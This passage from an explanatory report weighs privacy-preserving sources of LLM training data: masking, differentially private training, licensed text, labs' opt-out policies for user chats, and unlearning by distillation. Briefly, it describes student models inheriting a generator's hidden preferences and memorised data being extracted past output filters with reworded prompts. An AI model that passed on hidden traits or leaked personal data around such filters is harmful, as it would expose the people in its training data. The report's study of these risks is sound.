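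Masking does almost no harm to alignment, because the opinions, tone and disagreements in the text still come from the people who wrote it. This is true only if the lab replaces details one at a time. If a model rewrites the whole post, a student model trained on the result can pick up the rewriting model's attitudes, as happened in Tang and Yen's experiments.

### Training on real text with differential privacy

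A lab can also train on real text and use differential privacy to limit how much the model learns from any one piece of it. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights so that the model predicts that example better. The developer averages the gradients over a batch of examples. The private version shortens any gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a cap $C$, and adds random noise $z$ to the sum:

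$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\sigma C z\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The noise affects the average less as the batch size $B$ grows, so private training needs huge batches.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, at the time the largest open model trained privately from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, each on a batch of about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Olmo 3, a family of much larger models, used at most 5.9 trillion in pre-training.

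| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3. The proportional loss is largest on trivia, probably because a fact that appears in only a few documents can hardly change the weights once the developer has capped those documents' gradients and added noise.

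The guarantee has a privacy budget of 2 for each passage. An attacker who starts 50% sure that a passage was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure, ignoring the tiny allowance for failure. But Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If marit72's post appeared seven times, her budget would be 14, which is far too large to give her meaningful protection. The EDPB recommends removing duplicates to limit memorisation, which would also help here.

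In practice, VaultGemma did much better than the worst case. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near-copies. Every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some text.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links differential privacy to hallucination, a model's tendency to state false information as fact. A lab that uses differential privacy to reduce leaks about real people could therefore end up with a model that produces more false claims about them. That could also be a legal problem in Europe, because the EDPB holds that if a developer expects a model to output personal data, the output has to meet the GDPR's accuracy principle.

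Private training avoids a generator's quirks, but the model probably also learns less from rare voices and minority views, for the same reason that it learns less from rare facts. A lab could use private training only for fine-tuning, which takes much less compute but leaves the base model's training data unprotected. That would still suit a lab that has a legally sound base model and wants to add a small set of real medical conversations.

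### Licensed, public-domain and donated text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. So using only public-domain and openly licensed text doesn't seem to reduce model quality much when the amount of training text is the same.

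The amount of text available is the limit. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is roughly 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of Arcee's training mix. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes another large collection, with about 1.14 trillion tokens in the public domain and more under open licences. The two collections may overlap, so a lab can't simply add their token counts.

An open licence settles copyright but not privacy, because an author can't consent for the other people mentioned in a text. Old books are safer because the GDPR protects only living people. But they are less useful for training a modern assistant because they don't cover newer subjects, such as the drug lamotrigine. A model trained mostly on them might also pick up old attitudes.

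Donated conversations are closer to what a lab needs to train a chatbot. WildChat-1M, which NVIDIA lists among its training data, contains about a million chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI also lets organisations that use its API volunteer their inputs and outputs for training. People who donate chats know that others may read them, so they may leave out the embarrassing or frightening questions that a lab most needs to see.

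The chatbot's half of a donated chat is still synthetic data, even though a person agreed to share it.

### What labs do with their users' chats

The big American labs generally train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns this off, and generally don't train on chats from business customers. The details of their policies differ in ways that affect both privacy and the resulting data.

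According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users can opt out of having their new conversations used for training. But if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Parents can manage the opt-out setting for a linked teenager's account.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new terms as giving users a choice about whether Anthropic trains on their chats. Existing users had to make that choice to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and normally for 30 days otherwise. If the user disables training,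 Anthropic may still use chats that its safety systems flag, for example to train models that detect harmful content.

Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, human reviewers read some chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account and keeps for up to three years. Disconnecting the chats protects the user's privacy from the reviewers, but it also means that users can't delete Google's copies when they delete their own. Users also can't use the settings to stop Google from using their chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

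Microsoft has made a similar change to its coding assistant. Tech Newsday's *GitHub Copilot to train on user data by default* (2026) reports that from 24 April, individual users' prompts and the tool's answers could be used for training unless the users opted out.

These terms are mostly similar in Europe. Google relies on legitimate interest to train on ordinary chats from EU and UK users, who can object. It asks for consent before using audio and recordings from their live conversations. Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it wouldn't train on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice", and it's unclear whether that still applies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a separate rule for Europe when they describe their training settings.

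India's consent rule may require bigger changes from May 2027, because a setting that is on by default probably won't count as consent. A screen that makes each user choose, like Anthropic's, comes closer to meeting the rule.

### Who is missing from the chats?

No lab appears to publish figures on who opts out, so nobody outside the labs can measure how this skews the data. But a small difference between groups could have a large effect. Suppose that 10% of chats are about health, and that the people in half of those chats have opted out, compared with 10% for all other chats. The health share of the training data is then

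$$\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 5.8\%$$

so the lab loses almost half of the proportion it should have. These numbers are invented, but it's plausible that people with more to hide opt out more often. A bus driver who hasn't told her employer about her epilepsy has an obvious reason to.

The Stanford analysis *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that four of the six developers it studied appeared to include children's chats in their training data, and that some of the six offered no way to opt out of training. It covers policies from May 2025, and some of these terms have since changed.

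Real chats are probably the most valuable human data a lab can get for alignment. Users write short, vague and impatient messages, which simulated users rarely do. But the lab's own model wrote the replies, so they carry the same risks as its other synthetic data. A lab can avoid most of these risks by keeping the users' messages and having people write or correct the replies. Google's reviewers already suggest better responses for some chats.

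### Why a trained model can't simply delete someone

If someone asks a lab to erase a post they wrote, the lab can delete it from the dataset and leave it out of the next training run. Removing the post's influence from a finished model is much harder, because each step of training depends on the steps before it.

A model with a single weight can show the problem. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data. Trained on 8 and then 2, it goes to 4 and then to 3. If the lab had left out the 8, the weight would have ended at 1. The 8 moved the weight by 4, but subtracting 4 from the final value gives −1 instead of 1. To get the right answer, the lab has to start again without the 8. Retraining a model with billions of weights on trillions of tokens can take months.

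Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning training off doesn't remove a user's chats from finished models or from training that has already begun. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds that people's rights over training data are limited and that acting on their requests can be complex.

The EDPB acknowledges this difficulty. For now, its draft guidelines rely on output filters for sensitive data. In the longer term, it wants labs to consider unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. If unlearning could guarantee deletion, the EDPB would accept it as a possible alternative to filters or retraining.

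Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data, while the interference with the person's rights continues. This seems right, and filters also leak. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes earlier work on a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy of training text. Prompts slightly altered to ask for a different style still extracted the memorised information.

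### Unlearning works better with a fresh student

Current unlearning methods have a similar weakness. A common one trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget and well on the text it should keep, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The model then seems to have forgotten, but a little fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that seems to have forgotten something has actually lost it. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In one experiment, they trained the model to give the same outputs as one that had never seen Korean. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first relearned the language much faster because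 its weights still held much of what it had learned.

Lee and colleagues then trained new student models, with random starting weights, on the outputs of models that had been through ordinary unlearning. The students kept the English and relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned models did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained only on filtered data. The result was similar when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

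This fits the theory of subliminal learning. A student with random weights doesn't share a starting point with the model it imitates, so it doesn't pick up that model's hidden preferences or its suppressed knowledge.

Training a new student model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They shrank the unlearned model's weights and mixed in random noise, then trained this damaged model on the undamaged version's outputs. More damage made the forgetting more robust, but the retraining then took more computing. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering would require them to check all of it.

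Here synthetic data could serve both privacy and safety, since a lab could use the same process to remove a dangerous skill or a set of personal records. But the evidence so far covers only skills, in small models. Making a model forget Korean is very different from making it forget that one woman has epilepsy, and a regulator would want proof for each person. The student models also learned from the unlearned model's probabilities on the original training text. To protect privacy, a lab would first have to remove marit72's post from that text, or have the unlearned model write new text instead. Doing this for every request would be too expensive for any lab, so it would probably have to handle requests in batches.

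### Choosing between the options

For pre-training, combining masked web text with licensed text looks better than replacing human writing altogether. It lowers quality only slightly, and labs already accept the remaining legal risk. For fine-tuning, a modest number of real messages from people who clearly agreed would probably help alignment most, because human text is best at reducing a quirk when it comes from the kind of conversation where the quirk appears. Synthetic data makes more sense for subjects where few people would agree, or where collecting real examples would mean collecting other people's secrets.

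The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Option | Legal risk | Quality | Risk of inheriting a generator's traits | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text with details masked | Medium: the lab still copies the text, and masking misses people | Close to the original | Low | Good for the source page, poor for whether a person wrote it |
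| Real text with differential privacy | Medium for collection, low for leaks | About five years behind | Low | Same as the source text |
| Licensed, public-domain or donated text | Low to medium: it may describe people who never agreed | Good, but supply is limited | Low, except for chatbot replies in donated chats | Very good |
| Users' chats | Medium in the EU; high in India from May 2027 without clear consent | Very good for realistic requests | Low for users' messages, high for the model's replies | Good until the lab disconnects chats from accounts |
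| Unlearning, then a fresh student | Medium: no guarantee that personal data is gone | Depends on the unlearned model | High for visible habits, lower for hidden traits | Good within the lab |
| Synthetic replacement | Low with no real text in the prompt, higher for rewrites | Often good, but less varied and realistic | High, especially with a shared base model | Good for the generator, poor for the generator's own data |
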